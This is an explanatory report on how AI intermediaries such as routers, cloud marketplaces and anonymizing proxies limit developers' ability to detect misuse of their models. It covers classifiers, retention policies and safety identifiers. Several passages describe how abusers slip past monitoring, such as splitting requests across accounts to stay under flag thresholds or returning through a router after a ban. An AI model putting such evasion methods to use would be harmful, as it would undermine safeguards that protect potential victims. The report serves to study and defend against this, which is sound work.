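# AI Intermediaries That Choose Not to Monitor, and the Misuse That Developers Cannot See

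## What are AI intermediaries, and how is misuse of a model normally detected?

An AI intermediary is a company that passes requests to an AI model on behalf of others, or hosts the model for them. It operates between the upstream developer and the end user. The upstream developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trained the model and sets its usage policy. The end user is the person or program whose request the model answers. Many people who use a large language model have no account with its developer and may not know which developer it is.

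Intermediaries matter for safety because developers look for misuse, meaning use that breaks the law or their usage policy, largely by examining requests and tracing them to accounts. An intermediary between the user and the developer may hold information that the developer lacks. Some intermediaries also practice deliberate non-monitoring, meaning they choose not to store their users' requests, screen them or trace them to users, although they could.

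### Five kinds of intermediary

The kinds overlap, and a single request can pass through more than one of them.

- A cloud marketplace sells access to models from several developers as part of a cloud company's services, usually running them in its own data centers. Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Foundry are two of the large ones.
- A routing service, such as OpenRouter, gives customers one address and one bill for many developers' models and forwards each request to the right place.
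- An app built on a developer's API (the interface through which software sends requests to a model) wraps the model in a product of its own, for instance a code editor or a customer-service chatbot.
- An anonymizing proxy forwards chats after removing details that point to the sender. The search company DuckDuckGo strips out users' IP addresses, so that requests appear to come from DuckDuckGo itself.
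- An unauthorized relay resells access without the developer's permission, often in countries where the developer does not sell. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 such "shadow APIs" in use across 187 research papers. Individuals without transparent identities ran 15 of the 17.

### One request, there and back

Suppose a programmer types a question into a coding app whose maker buys access to models through a routing service. The app adds its own instructions, and perhaps some of the programmer's project files, and sends everything to the router with a key that the router issued to the app's maker. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the router checks the key, picks one of its own accounts with the model's developer, attaches that account's credential and forwards the request. The developer's servers run the model,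 and the answer streams back along the same path. The router records how many tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill) the exchange used.

The app's encrypted connection ends at the router, which opens a second encrypted connection to the developer. Between the two, the whole question and the whole answer exist as readable text. The operator of an ordinary router is therefore able to read its customers' traffic, even if it says that it does not.

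| Party | What it could record | What it normally lacks |
|---|---|---|
| App maker | The user's login, IP address and payment details; every conversation in the app | What the same person does in other apps |
| Routing service | The app maker's account; the full text of requests and answers; times and token counts | Who the app's user is, unless the app maker passes on a code or name |
| Upstream developer | The router's account; the full text; its own classifier scores | Which of the router's customers sent the request, and which user stands behind that customer, unless someone passes it on |

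A cloud marketplace can prevent a model's developer from seeing how customers use the model at all. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models inside its own Azure environment and states that customers' prompts and answers are not available to OpenAI. Amazon Web Services (AWS) does its own abuse detection on Bedrock. Its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that AWS does not give outside model providers the inputs and outputs it retains.

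Some cloud arrangements work differently, so knowing which company bills a customer is not enough to tell who can see the customer's text. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists several cloud offerings in which Anthropic itself processes the data. It also lists Bedrock and a Google-managed service, in which the cloud company processes the data. Google requires customers of certain recent Claude models to let it share their prompts and responses with Anthropic for abuse monitoring.

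### How a developer detects misuse by a direct customer

Without an intermediary, the customer holds an account with the developer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each run their own version of the process described below, and Microsoft runs a similar one for the models it hosts.

Detection begins with a classifier, an automated system that scores a request or an answer for signs of misuse. Anthropic builds its classifiers out of Claude models, each prompted or specially trained to spot one type of violation, and can run several at once during a conversation. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that the company can respond to a score immediately by adding instructions that steer the model away from, say, writing malware, or in a narrow set of cases by stopping the answer entirely. OpenAI may hold back a streaming answer while it runs further checks. Anthropic also compares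 hashes (digital fingerprints) of images uploaded to its own products with databases of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

Developers also keep abuse-monitoring logs, which are temporary records that let someone review an exchange later. OpenAI says its logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs, and it keeps them for up to 30 days by default. Google's *Abuse monitoring* gives a retention period of 55 days for the Gemini API. Anthropic normally deletes API traffic within 30 days, but its *How long do you store my organization's data?* allows it to keep content flagged by its classifiers for up to two years.

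With a log and an account name, the developer can link requests to each other. This is cross-request detection, and it catches misuse that a classifier judging one message at a time would miss. Microsoft scores an account on how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, and signs of intent, such as repeated attempts to jailbreak the model (to talk it out of its safeguards). Anthropic uses what it calls hierarchical summarization, in which software summarizes individual interactions and then analyzes the summaries for account-level misuse. The company gives automated influence operations as an example of misuse that may be visible only in aggregate. An account might generate several thousand political posts in different voices, each unremarkable on its own.

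These detection methods work best when each account belongs to one actor. If an account belongs to a company with a hundred thousand users, a worrying pattern could come from one person or from fifty unconnected people. OpenAI therefore recommends, but does not require, that such customers attach a safety identifier, a stable and usually hashed code for each user.

Humans then review a fraction of the flagged material. By default, Microsoft first sends flagged material to another AI model, which checks the classifier's verdict. An employee steps in if that model's confidence is too low or it is unavailable. For ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes trained staff who read a flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and the user's behavior over time, because automated systems can detect a signal but miss the intent behind it. It is hard to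 tell from outside how much human review adds. Microsoft lets some customers opt out, but warns that detection may be less accurate without human review.

The last step is usually a sanction. If an organization's requests to GPT-5 repeatedly reach OpenAI's high-risk thresholds, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organization's access to the model. Google's sanctions range from an email to usage limits, temporary suspension and account closure. But under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may limit access to its most capable hacking-related models while it is still reviewing the activity.

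Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts between January and June 2026, along with 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans, or roughly one for every nine or ten appeals. The total includes accounts banned for breaking Anthropic's other terms, including its rules on supported countries, so it is not a count of dangerous users. It also doesn't measure how much misuse went unnoticed. The figures do show that Anthropic enforces its rules mainly by account, and a great many people may use a single intermediary's account.

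### Four choices that people run together

When a company advertises that it does not monitor its users, it could mean any of four things, each with different consequences for detecting misuse.

An intermediary that doesn't store content has none to review later and will find it much harder to spot patterns over weeks, but it can still run a classifier on each request before discarding the text. OpenRouter leaves prompt logging off by default but still screens requests for CSAM as they pass through, including those sent under a no-retention setting. Microsoft exempts some customers from storage and human review, but it may still run automated review on their prompts as they arrive and restrict their access based on the results.

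Deciding whether to screen chats is separate from deciding whether to store them. An app maker can save years of chat history for its users' convenience and never run a classifier over any of it. If users turn on DuckDuckGo's optional backup feature, the company stores their chats with end-to-end encryption. It cannot read the stored chats, so it cannot use them to detect misuse.

A third possibility is that the company does not identify its users, either because it requires no login or because it does not check the names they give. It can still screen and store everything they type. It can also link their requests to some extent. For example, OpenAI suggests that products send a session ID in place of a hashed username for users who have not logged in. But the company cannot keep a banned person out, because that person can return as a new user.

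Finally, a company may know who its users are without passing their identities to the developer. A routing service can hold a customer's name, card number and full history while the developer sees only the router's own credential. The router can then investigate and ban one individual, but the developer can't, and its bluntest remedy is to cut off the router and all its users. In other cases, an app maker keeps no chats but sends a hashed code for the user with each request. The developer is then better placed than the app maker to spot a pattern, even though it doesn't know the user's name.

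### Zero data retention

Zero data retention (ZDR) is an arrangement under which a provider does not keep requests or answers after processing them, apart from stated exceptions. Companies word it differently. Anthropic promises not to store prompts or responses "at rest after the API response is returned". AWS says that it writes no request or response data to durable storage and shares none with the model provider. OpenAI's version excludes customer content from its abuse-monitoring logs and changes how some features save data. OpenAI treats those logs separately from what it calls application state, which is the data a feature needs to save to work, such as a stored conversation. Some features still save application state for customers with ZDR.

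Zero data retention (ZDR) has exceptions. Anthropic may keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years even under ZDR. OpenAI scans images for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) under every arrangement and retains suspect images for manual review. ZDR therefore mainly limits the storage of unflagged content, and providers can still screen what passes through their models.

A zero data retention (ZDR) commitment also binds only the company that makes it. *AI Privacy*, from the code editor company Zed, describes a typical arrangement in which Zed does not retain prompts by default and its agreements with model providers require ZDR, except for certain models whose providers insist on retention for safety. Another app maker could sign the same agreements and keep every chat on its own servers. OpenAI makes customers with ZDR responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies,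 which assumes that those customers have some way to detect violations. When the intermediary keeps nothing either, neither company has ordinary records to search if someone suspects misuse a month later.

### Choice, inability and fraud

A company can choose not to monitor only if it is able to read users' requests, and some systems remove that ability. In AEGIS, a router built by Xie and colleagues, the text is readable only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), hardware that processes data without letting the machine's operator read it. The user's software checks cryptographic proof of which program is running in the TEE and releases the request only if the check succeeds. Encryption hides the text from the operator and adds about six milliseconds per request.

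The operator of AEGIS can still see which customer is calling, when, how long the messages are and how many tokens they use, so it can bill a customer or cut one off. But it cannot read a suspicious prompt, even if it wants to. This inability is partly a choice, because someone had to decide to install the hardware, and an operator that would rather not know what the prompts contain has a reason to install it.

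Fraud is a different problem. An unauthorized relay hides its route from the developer, and perhaps from its customers too. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, 11 of 24 endpoints failed a fingerprint check on whether the advertised model was answering, though the researchers do not claim to have proved intent. The operator of such a relay may read its users' traffic and learn a good deal about them while keeping that information from the developer. It has the same access to readable text as any other router, and Xie and colleagues warn that a malicious router can search the traffic for passwords and keys.

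In other cases the seller has no account of its own. AWS's *Resource Hijacking* describes attackers who take over a cloud customer's credentials, sell other people access to the models on Bedrock, and leave the customer with the bill. When the developer or cloud company traces the misuse, it finds the account of the victim, who made no choice about monitoring.

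## Which intermediaries do not monitor their users, and why?

Duck.ai, OpenRouter and Venice all advertise privacy, and by default none of them stores ordinary prompts. They differ more on whether they screen requests, identify users and pass identities on. Duck.ai, DuckDuckGo's chatbot, anonymizes requests and forwards them to models run by Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral, Microsoft's Azure and a smaller host called Tinfoil. Venice hosts open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. It also resells access to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, removing users' details from the requests.

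The companies publish their policies in documents such as DuckDuckGo's *How does Duck.ai protect my privacy?* and Venice's *Privacy*. Customers mostly have to take these statements on trust, except where a model runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE).

| Choice | Duck.ai | OpenRouter | Venice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store prompts? | No, unless the user shares a chat as feedback or turns on encrypted storage | No, unless the customer opts in, the request goes to a "Safety Retention" endpoint, or it may contain CSAM | No, in normal use |
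| Screen them? | Uploaded images and files, for CSAM | All requests, for CSAM | Describes no screening of content |
| Identify users? | Says it cannot tell who sent a prompt | Yes, by account | Partly, by account or wallet and IP address |
| Pass an identity on? | No | A hashed one, to some providers | No |

### What the three companies keep and check

DuckDuckGo has ZDR terms with every provider behind Duck.ai. OpenAI and Anthropic may still hold a chat in memory for up to an hour to save computing costs, and Anthropic may also keep chats where the law requires or "as necessary to combat malicious use". Because DuckDuckGo removes the IP address, Anthropic would have the text of a suspicious chat but know only that it came from DuckDuckGo, which would have no copy to match to a user. DuckDuckGo lists no exception for legal requirements or malicious use for the Claude models that Azure runs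 as a backup, so whether a chat with Claude can be kept may depend on whether Anthropic or Azure processes it.

DuckDuckGo's *Duck.ai Privacy Policy and Terms of Service*, last updated on October 1, 2026, is looser than the help page. It gives providers up to 30 days to delete chats, with exceptions for safety and legal compliance, and leaves any stricter terms to a notice in each chat. The help page is more specific and probably describes current practice.

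Two of Duck.ai's free models, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 31B, run at Tinfoil inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), so Tinfoil cannot read the prompts or the answers. OpenAI and Google trained these models but are not involved in running them, so they do not see the prompts or answers either. Whichever model the user picks, DuckDuckGo sends images and files outside the encrypted channel to a moderation company that checks them for CSAM. It does not send text for this check.

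OpenRouter stores prompts if a customer turns on logging or accepts a 1% discount in return for letting the company use its data. It also labels some endpoints (each is one model at one provider) "Safety Retention", which means that OpenRouter or the provider may keep prompts and answers to prevent abuse, but not to train models. OpenRouter states that this can include requests that were never flagged. Google has required Safety Retention for its models on Vertex, its cloud AI service, since October 18, 2026. Its version is narrower and covers what its classifiers flag, which Google may keep for up to 90 days.

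Customers can refuse Safety Retention, but they lose access to some models. Enterprise accounts exclude it by default, while self-serve accounts allow it, even for requests marked `zdr: true`. An individual programmer who asks for zero retention may therefore have some data retained without noticing.

Venice handles prompts differently depending on the model. With "Anonymous" models, the developer receives the prompt without the user's Venice identity and applies its own retention rules. *Restructure docs* (Aquino, 2026), a draft revision of Venice's documentation, covered two Chinese developers, listing a retention period of 90 days for MiniMax and no documented period for Moonshot. The AI agent project OpenClaw warns its users that these models are not fully private because the developer receives the prompts. Venice's "Private" models run under zero data retention (ZDR) contracts, and some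 models run in trusted execution environments (TEEs). For the most protected models, the user's software encrypts the prompt, and Venice relays text it cannot read. Users of those models lose web search and memory, which need readable text.

DuckDuckGo and OpenRouter examine some user text for business purposes. DuckDuckGo takes a random sample of messages, has the model provider sort each into one of about 40 topics, such as coding help or health questions, then stores the topic and discards the message. OpenRouter samples prompts in a similar way for its model rankings. A company could use the same method to estimate how much misuse passes through its service, without storing anyone's chats. But because DuckDuckGo samples each message separately and stores no identifier, it could not tell whether several worrying messages came from the same person.

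OpenRouter knows the most about its customers. Its *Privacy Policy* (2025), since replaced, already said that the company collected IP addresses and purchase details, and that it used data to investigate abuse. The company also keeps activity logs and does not offer to delete them on request. OpenRouter monitors customers more closely when it stores their content itself. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to company policies, recorded new terms under which software screens files stored with OpenRouter for CSAM and malware, and staff may open them to investigate a suspected violation.

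Venice may process IP addresses, request times and account or cryptocurrency-wallet identifiers, and lists abuse prevention as one purpose. These records may not identify a person. Aquino's draft advised users to mask their IP address with a VPN (a service that routes traffic through another address) and to sign up with a disposable email address. DuckDuckGo passes on the user's region and, if the user agrees, a city-level location, but nothing that would let a developer distinguish between users in the same city. Its terms allow it to suspend people who misuse Duck.ai, but it is unclear how it would recognize them.

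### Confidential material

The best argument for not monitoring is that users send sensitive information. LiveKit, which supplies infrastructure for voice agents, cites patients describing symptoms and customers reading back account numbers, and it offers only zero-data-retention (ZDR) models in its inference service. Lawyers have a professional duty to make reasonable efforts to protect clients' information, and a business that is careless with a trade secret can lose legal protection for it. An intermediary that copies this material creates another place it can leak from, with no benefit to a user who only wanted the request forwarded. Some people may also avoid asking about an illness or an abusive partner if they think somebody could read the question.

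These are strong reasons not to store text, but much weaker reasons not to screen it automatically. The provider has to process the text anyway, as DuckDuckGo's *Do any of these providers see my prompts?* acknowledges. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* describes safety systems that already assess individual interactions under ZDR.

Human review is harder to reconcile with confidentiality than automated screening is. A defense lawyer's notes on a client's crime, or a survivor's account of abuse, may closely resemble the content a classifier is built to flag, and a stranger would read them if the classifier flagged them by mistake. An intermediary could let the classifier block requests without sending any to staff, but then nobody would catch its mistakes unless the user complained.

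A hashed code for each user contains none of the user's text, but a stable code links everything one person asks, so a single revealing prompt can identify who wrote the rest. In 2006 AOL released about 20 million searches with numbers in place of users' names. Reporters at the *New York Times* worked out from the searches alone that user 4417749 was Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia. An intermediary could reduce this risk by changing each user's code every week or so, though slow patterns would then be harder to detect. The AOL case is therefore a stronger argument against permanent codes than against passing on any code at all.

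### Duties to collect little

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows companies to handle only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, and to keep it only as long as that purpose requires. It gives health data extra protection, and fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. In the United States, the health-privacy law HIPAA requires a hospital to sign a contract, called a business associate agreement, with any vendor that handles patient records on its behalf. The contract limits what the vendor may do with them. A router that needs a prompt for a few seconds would have trouble justifying keeping it for a year to a European regulator or a hospital's lawyers.

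But the data a company needs depends on its purpose, and preventing abuse can be a lawful purpose. The GDPR's preamble recognizes fraud prevention as a legitimate interest. A company may log or screen requests if it can show a good reason and a proportionate method. The regulation also lists pseudonyms as a safeguard, so data minimization supports sending a hashed code in place of a name more than it supports sending nothing.

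US health rules give a company even less excuse to avoid attributing requests to individual users. HIPAA's security rule requires hospitals and their vendors to assign a unique name or number to each user of a system that holds electronic patient records, and to record activity in that system. The rule does not require anyone to send those identifiers to a model's developer. Still, a vendor that could not tell one hospital employee's requests from another's would have difficulty complying with HIPAA, the law it might cite as its reason for not monitoring them.

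### Breaches and court orders

A company cannot lose or surrender text it never stored. Venice made this argument in an older version of its documentation, warning that companies share user data with advertisers and governments and that breaches are common even at well-meaning companies. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a database of the Chinese developer DeepSeek open to the internet, with chat histories among more than a million log entries.

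A court can override a deletion policy, as happened in the *New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit against OpenAI. The *Times* and other publishers argued that OpenAI was deleting chats that might show ChatGPT reproducing their articles. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy commitments, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. The duty to preserve new chats ended on September 26, though OpenAI had to keep those it had already saved. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

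OpenAI's *Your data* allows abuse-monitoring logs to be kept beyond the normal 30 days where "longer retention is required by law". A court order required this for four and a half months, covering the free and individual paid versions of ChatGPT and ordinary API traffic. OpenAI told API customers with ZDR that the order did not affect them, since the company had no logs of their requests to preserve. The order shows that not storing text protects people better than promising to delete it later.

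But if a routing service deleted all its own records and sent requests to OpenAI without ZDR, its users' words would still have been in the preserved logs, though perhaps without their names.

The case gives no similar argument against screening. If a company computes a score in memory and discards it, no record is left for a court to order preserved. Hashed codes are slightly more exposed to court orders, because a court could make the intermediary reveal which customer a code belongs to, but only if the intermediary has kept the means of matching codes to customers.

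### Cost and competition

Cost is a poor reason for not storing text. A million requests of 5,000 tokens each take up roughly 20 gigabytes, which a large cloud company will store for less than a dollar a month. OpenRouter even gives customers a 1% discount in exchange for their text. Using the text to find misuse is expensive, because the intermediary has to run a classifier over every request, train reviewers, hear appeals and answer the police. A small reseller may be unable to afford reviewers, or perhaps even a good classifier. Passing on a hashed code, by contrast, only requires adding one short field to each request.

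A company can also store only the material that matters most. DigitalOcean, a cloud company, describes itself as a pass-through for batches of requests to OpenAI and Anthropic models and does not retain them. But its retention schedule allows it to keep policy-violating content for up to a year as evidence for law enforcement.

Business customers want privacy, and developers compete to offer it. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI expected to serve its most advanced models to businesses without retaining their data, while Anthropic was requiring 30 days' retention for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. News came a day later that Anthropic would soften its rule for eligible enterprise customers. The decisions came too close together to show that one caused the other, but both companies were evidently under pressure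 from the same customers.

Routing services add to that pressure. OpenRouter lists each provider's retention policy and lets customers exclude providers that do not meet their requirements. A provider that keeps logs to look for misuse can therefore lose business to one that does not, even if no customer complains.

Competition is a better explanation for non-monitoring than a justification, because customers reward a company for keeping no records, while the people a scammer or stalker among them might harm have no say in the purchase. Competition also does not push equally toward all four choices. Most business buyers want to know that nobody will store their text, read it or train on it, and a company can promise that while still screening the text automatically. Identifiers are a more serious problem for Duck.ai, which DuckDuckGo offers as a way to use leading models "without being tracked",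 because a permanent code for each user would be a form of tracking even if it served a good purpose.

### Avoiding knowledge

A less admirable reason for not monitoring is that knowing about misuse creates obligations. Under US federal law, for example, an online provider must report apparent CSAM once it knows about it, but has no general duty to search for it. A company that has seen evidence of a customer's crime may also find it harder to deny responsibility later. Outsiders may be unable to tell a company that avoids monitoring for these reasons from one that does so to protect privacy.

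There appears to be no public evidence that DuckDuckGo, OpenRouter or Venice acts on this motive. Their policies don't mention it, but no company would advertise it. OpenRouter and DuckDuckGo have acted in ways that a company mainly trying to avoid knowledge would not. OpenRouter announced in 2026 that it would screen all traffic for CSAM, and DuckDuckGo reports the CSAM that it finds in uploads.

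Venice is a more ambiguous case. Aquino's draft included an index page that advertised access to models "with no content filtering", and its advice about VPNs and disposable addresses would help users hide from Venice itself. But a company that sincerely believed in privacy and free expression might publish the same things. Venice also uses metadata to prevent abuse, which suggests that it wants to know something about its users, if not what they write.

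DuckDuckGo protects itself by requiring users to cover its losses if their use of Duck.ai leads to a lawsuit. However, it would struggle to collect the money because it takes care not to identify its users.

There is evidence outside AI of a company acting on this motive. Aimster, a file-sharing service, encrypted its users' exchanges and then argued that it could not know which songs they were copying. In 2003 a US appeals court rejected that argument and treated the encryption as a way to avoid knowing. Similar evidence against an AI intermediary would probably have to come from internal messages or testimony showing, for example, that a lawyer advised engineers to drop a planned classifier because of what it might find.

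## What can the developer still see when requests arrive through an intermediary?

If an intermediary forwards its users' requests to the developer's API, the developer receives the full text even when the intermediary never looks at it. The developer can run its classifiers over all of that text and can refuse to answer. It mainly loses information about who sent each request and what else that person sent. When a cloud company runs the model itself, the developer usually doesn't receive the text either, and the cloud company takes over looking for misuse.

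The table shows what reaches the developer in each case. The last column covers cloud providers that process the text themselves, as AWS does on Bedrock and Microsoft does with OpenAI's models.

| Signal | Intermediary forwards requests to the developer's API | Cloud company runs the model |
|---|---|---|
| Text of requests and answers | Yes, in full | No |
| IP address and location | Usually only those of the intermediary's servers | No |
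| Payment and identity data | The intermediary's, not the user's | At most, what the cloud passes on about its customer |
| Account history | Yes, but with all the intermediary's users in one pool | No |
| Links between one user's requests | Within a conversation; beyond that, only with an identifier | No |
| Links across accounts | Only through similarities in the text | No |
| Purpose of the app | Often, from the instructions that the app adds | At most, what the customer declared |

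### Requests forwarded to the developer's API

Whoever runs the model can read the text of a request, unless the model runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). A coding app or a proxy may discard its own copy, but OpenAI or Anthropic can still classify the request when it arrives. They can therefore catch much of the most blatant misuse, because they can recognize a request for a nerve agent recipe without knowing who wrote it. The text may also reveal more about the user than the intermediary intended, since people paste in emails with their signatures and programmers send file paths that contain their usernames.

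The developer usually can't see the user's IP address, which would have given it a rough location and a way to notice several accounts sharing one connection. DuckDuckGo removes the address on purpose, but ordinary apps also hide it as a side effect of sending requests from their own servers. Live voice chat can be an exception. With OpenAI's Realtime API, an app can give the user's device a short-lived key to connect directly to OpenAI, which exposes the device's address.

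The developer also cannot see users' payment data, for a similar reason. It bills the intermediary, so it cannot notice when one stolen card pays for five users' subscriptions. The intermediary might notice, if it takes cards.

The developer can see the intermediary's account history, which combines the activity of all its users. An account with no recorded violations in three years may send a request from someone who joined the app that morning. Past warnings are just as hard to interpret, since the person who caused them may have left.

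The developer can still partly link one person's requests. Chat software commonly sends the earlier messages along with each new one, so the developer can read the conversation so far. Recognizing that two requests belong to the same conversation can still be difficult. OpenAI says its separate system for monitoring model misbehavior can identify continuations of a conversation when an app uses certain features that preserve context. The system does not cover the Chat Completions API, another common way of calling the models. The developer has little to connect a new conversation with the same user's earlier ones.

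Some misuse is visible only across conversations. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes an attacker who opens many accounts and has each one ask an AI agent for a harmless-looking part of a hacking task. To notice the attack, the developer would have to group the requests. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that putting an attacker's requests in separate groups can let the attack through, while grouping unrelated users' requests together can get innocent people blocked.

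The developer has to rely on the text of requests to link separate accounts, because it can no longer match cards, phone numbers or IP addresses. It can search for near-identical prompts from different customers. Someone OpenAI bans from ChatGPT can return to its models through a router, and OpenAI may not recognize them unless they reuse the same prompts.

The developer is more likely to still see the app's purpose. Most apps add instructions to each request, for example that the model is tutoring high-school chemistry students, and this context helps the developer interpret a question about toxic gases. If a router carries thousands of apps on one account, the developer has to work out the purpose from each request. It also can't verify the instructions, so anyone can falsely claim that their users are licensed toxicologists.

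### Models that run in a cloud

On Bedrock, AWS places each developer's models in a dedicated account. The developer cannot enter that account, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, so its own investigators cannot read the conversations. If AWS detects a possible violation, it may email its customer to ask for an explanation, and it may suspend customers who break the rules or do not reply.

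Anthropic briefly had more access. In June, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 on Bedrock only if they let AWS send their prompts and answers to Anthropic, to be kept for 30 days with human review. AWS no longer shares this text. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps it in its own systems for up to 30 days and carries out the human review that Anthropic requires for Fable 5 and its successors. It is unclear how much Anthropic learns about what the reviewers find.

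Cloud companies face the same problem of pooled users that developers do. Microsoft separates its abuse-monitoring data by customer resource, which is roughly one customer's installation of the service. If that customer makes an app, all the app's users appear under one resource. Without an identifier for each user, Microsoft can't find the person responsible for misuse any more easily than OpenAI could.

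Some models sold through a cloud are exceptions. Anthropic operates Claude in Microsoft Foundry even when customers choose the "Hosted on Azure" option. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* explains that under this option, prompts and answers stay on Azure infrastructure, where Anthropic can review flagged content, while classifier scores, identifiers and billing data go to Anthropic's own systems. Anthropic also processes prompts and answers on Claude Platform on AWS, which AWS sells alongside Bedrock. Where Anthropic does the processing, it sees roughly what it would see through its own API.

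Spreading a model across several hosts also makes misuse harder to detect. Suppose someone sends half of a harmful task to Claude on Bedrock and the other half to Anthropic's API. AWS has the first half, Anthropic has the second, and neither company can normally put them together.

### Safety identifiers

The app makes a safety identifier by running something stable, such as the user's email address, through a hash function, which turns it into a string of characters that is hard to convert back. The same address always produces the same string, so the developer can group the requests that carry that string.

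OpenAI's *Safety best practices* and Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* both make it voluntary for intermediaries to send user IDs. *API Safeguards Tools* adds that hashed IDs let Anthropic pinpoint violations more precisely.

Hashing an email address gives only limited anonymity, because anyone with a list of addresses can hash each one and look for a match. Two apps that hash the same address in the same way would also send the same code, so a developer could follow the person from one app to the other. An app can prevent both by mixing a secret value into the address before hashing it. The code then links requests only within that app.

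Identifiers do not carry over between OpenAI's APIs or sessions. An app that sends a user identifier with text requests has to send it again with each image request and each new voice session. If a programmer forgets to include it for voice, those sessions arrive without a user identifier. Session IDs, the substitute for visitors who have not logged in, are even less reliable, because a visitor who returns under a new session looks like a new person.

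The developer also has to trust the intermediary to identify users correctly. An app could send the same code for everyone, or a new random code with every request, either carelessly or on purpose. Random codes would let an intermediary look cooperative while revealing nothing, since no code would ever be flagged twice. A developer might notice if a million requests appeared to come from a million different people, but a subtler scheme would be harder to spot. Even an honest app will give an abuser a second code if it lets that person register twice. OpenAI asks apps to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, and suggests that requiring a credit card or ID card would reduce the risk.

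Anthropic has a more detailed system, in which a platform registers each of its customers and attaches a profile ID to their requests. *Create User Profile* includes fields for a name, a country, a hashed email address and the date the customer joined. The platform can also mark a customer as a company to which it resells Claude, so Anthropic would know that the profile may represent more users. All of these details are optional, and Anthropic does not verify them. But *User Profiles* also describes links that send a platform's customer to Anthropic's Verification Portal, and a profile can record approvals, such as one for cybersecurity work. A customer can therefore deal with Anthropic directly while buying access from someone else.

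### How routers pass identifiers on

When an app uses a router, a second company has to pass along the code that identifies each user. OpenRouter lets an app send a stable code for each user. When a model provider requires a user identity, OpenRouter sends a hash computed using the app's code and never forwards the code itself. If the app sends no code, all its requests share one account-level identity. The provider may then be able to tell one OpenRouter customer from another, but it cannot tell apart two people who use the same customer's app.

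OpenRouter also lets organizations register their users and mark them inactive, but only for record-keeping. An inactive user's requests still go through, so an app maker that wants to ban someone has to do it in its own software.

Vercel, a web-hosting company that runs a routing service called AI Gateway, forwards the code an app uses to identify each user. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta models as recipients, and Vercel still sends the code if it switches the request to a backup model or provider. In at least one of the formats it accepts, Vercel keeps only the first 64 characters of a code, so an app that starts every code with its own long name could accidentally make different users look like one.

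If an intermediary forwards the code unchanged and OpenAI warns the app maker about it, the app maker can look it up in its own records. With OpenRouter's combined hash, the app maker would probably need OpenRouter's help to find the user. Vercel still attaches the code when Azure or Bedrock runs the model, but the cloud company is then normally the one that can use it.

### An invented example

This invented example shows why pooling matters. An app with 5,000 users sends 1,000,000 requests a month through one account, or 200 per user. One user is trying to write malware, and the developer's classifier flags 40 of that person's 200 requests. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else's requests, or about 1,000.

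| What the developer counts | Requests | Flags | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole account | 1,000,000 | About 1,040 | 0.104% |
| The abuser | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| An average innocent user | 200 | 0.2 | 0.1% |

Without identifiers, the developer sees only the first row. The abuser's 40 flags raise the account's flag rate from 0.1% to 0.104% and make up less than 4% of its flags. They would not stand out, because the monthly number of false alarms would differ from its average by more than 30 in about a third of months by chance alone.

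The developer can block all 40 of the abuser's flagged requests as they arrive. Its staff could also read all 1,040 flagged exchanges and perhaps notice that some concern the same malware. But the developer cannot easily find the abuser's other 160 requests, which are among nearly 999,000 that the classifier did not flag.

With an identifier for each user, the developer can see the second row. If it investigates anyone with five or more flags in a month, it will find the abuser, who has eight times that many. If false alarms were spread randomly across users, there would be only about a 1% chance that even one of the other 4,999 users would reach five. If the developer still had all 200 of the abuser's requests, it could also check whether the unflagged ones named a target or showed that the person was a security teacher preparing a class.

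However, false alarms are concentrated among people whose legitimate work resembles misuse. A nurse who asks about overdoses, or a researcher who tests software for weaknesses, might trigger dozens. The developer can use the identifier to decide whom to look at first, but someone still has to judge what the person was doing.

The abuser could also spread the 200 requests across several accounts on the app. With ten accounts, each would have 20 requests and four flags, just under the threshold. A rule based on the share of requests flagged would still catch them, because four flags in 20 is far too many to be chance. With 40 accounts, each would have five requests and one flag, and would be hard to tell from a light user who was wrongly flagged once. Identifiers therefore work best when the intermediary makes new accounts difficult to open.

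### Suspending one user or everyone

OpenAI's penalties depend on whether it can single out a user. When it is highly confident of a violation, OpenAI can block a user's safety identifier, and GPT-5 requests carrying that code then return an error. It lists suspicious biology and chemistry activity as grounds for these blocks. Under its rules for hacking, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings, if the organization sends identifiers, but may temporarily cut off the entire organization from the affected models if it doesn't.

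Without identifiers, the developer in the invented example must either cut off 4,999 innocent people to stop one abuser or leave the account open and let the abuser carry on. Suspending a larger intermediary harms more innocent people and loses the developer more revenue. A developer may therefore tolerate more misuse from a large intermediary than from a small one, which would make large intermediaries a better place for abusers to hide.

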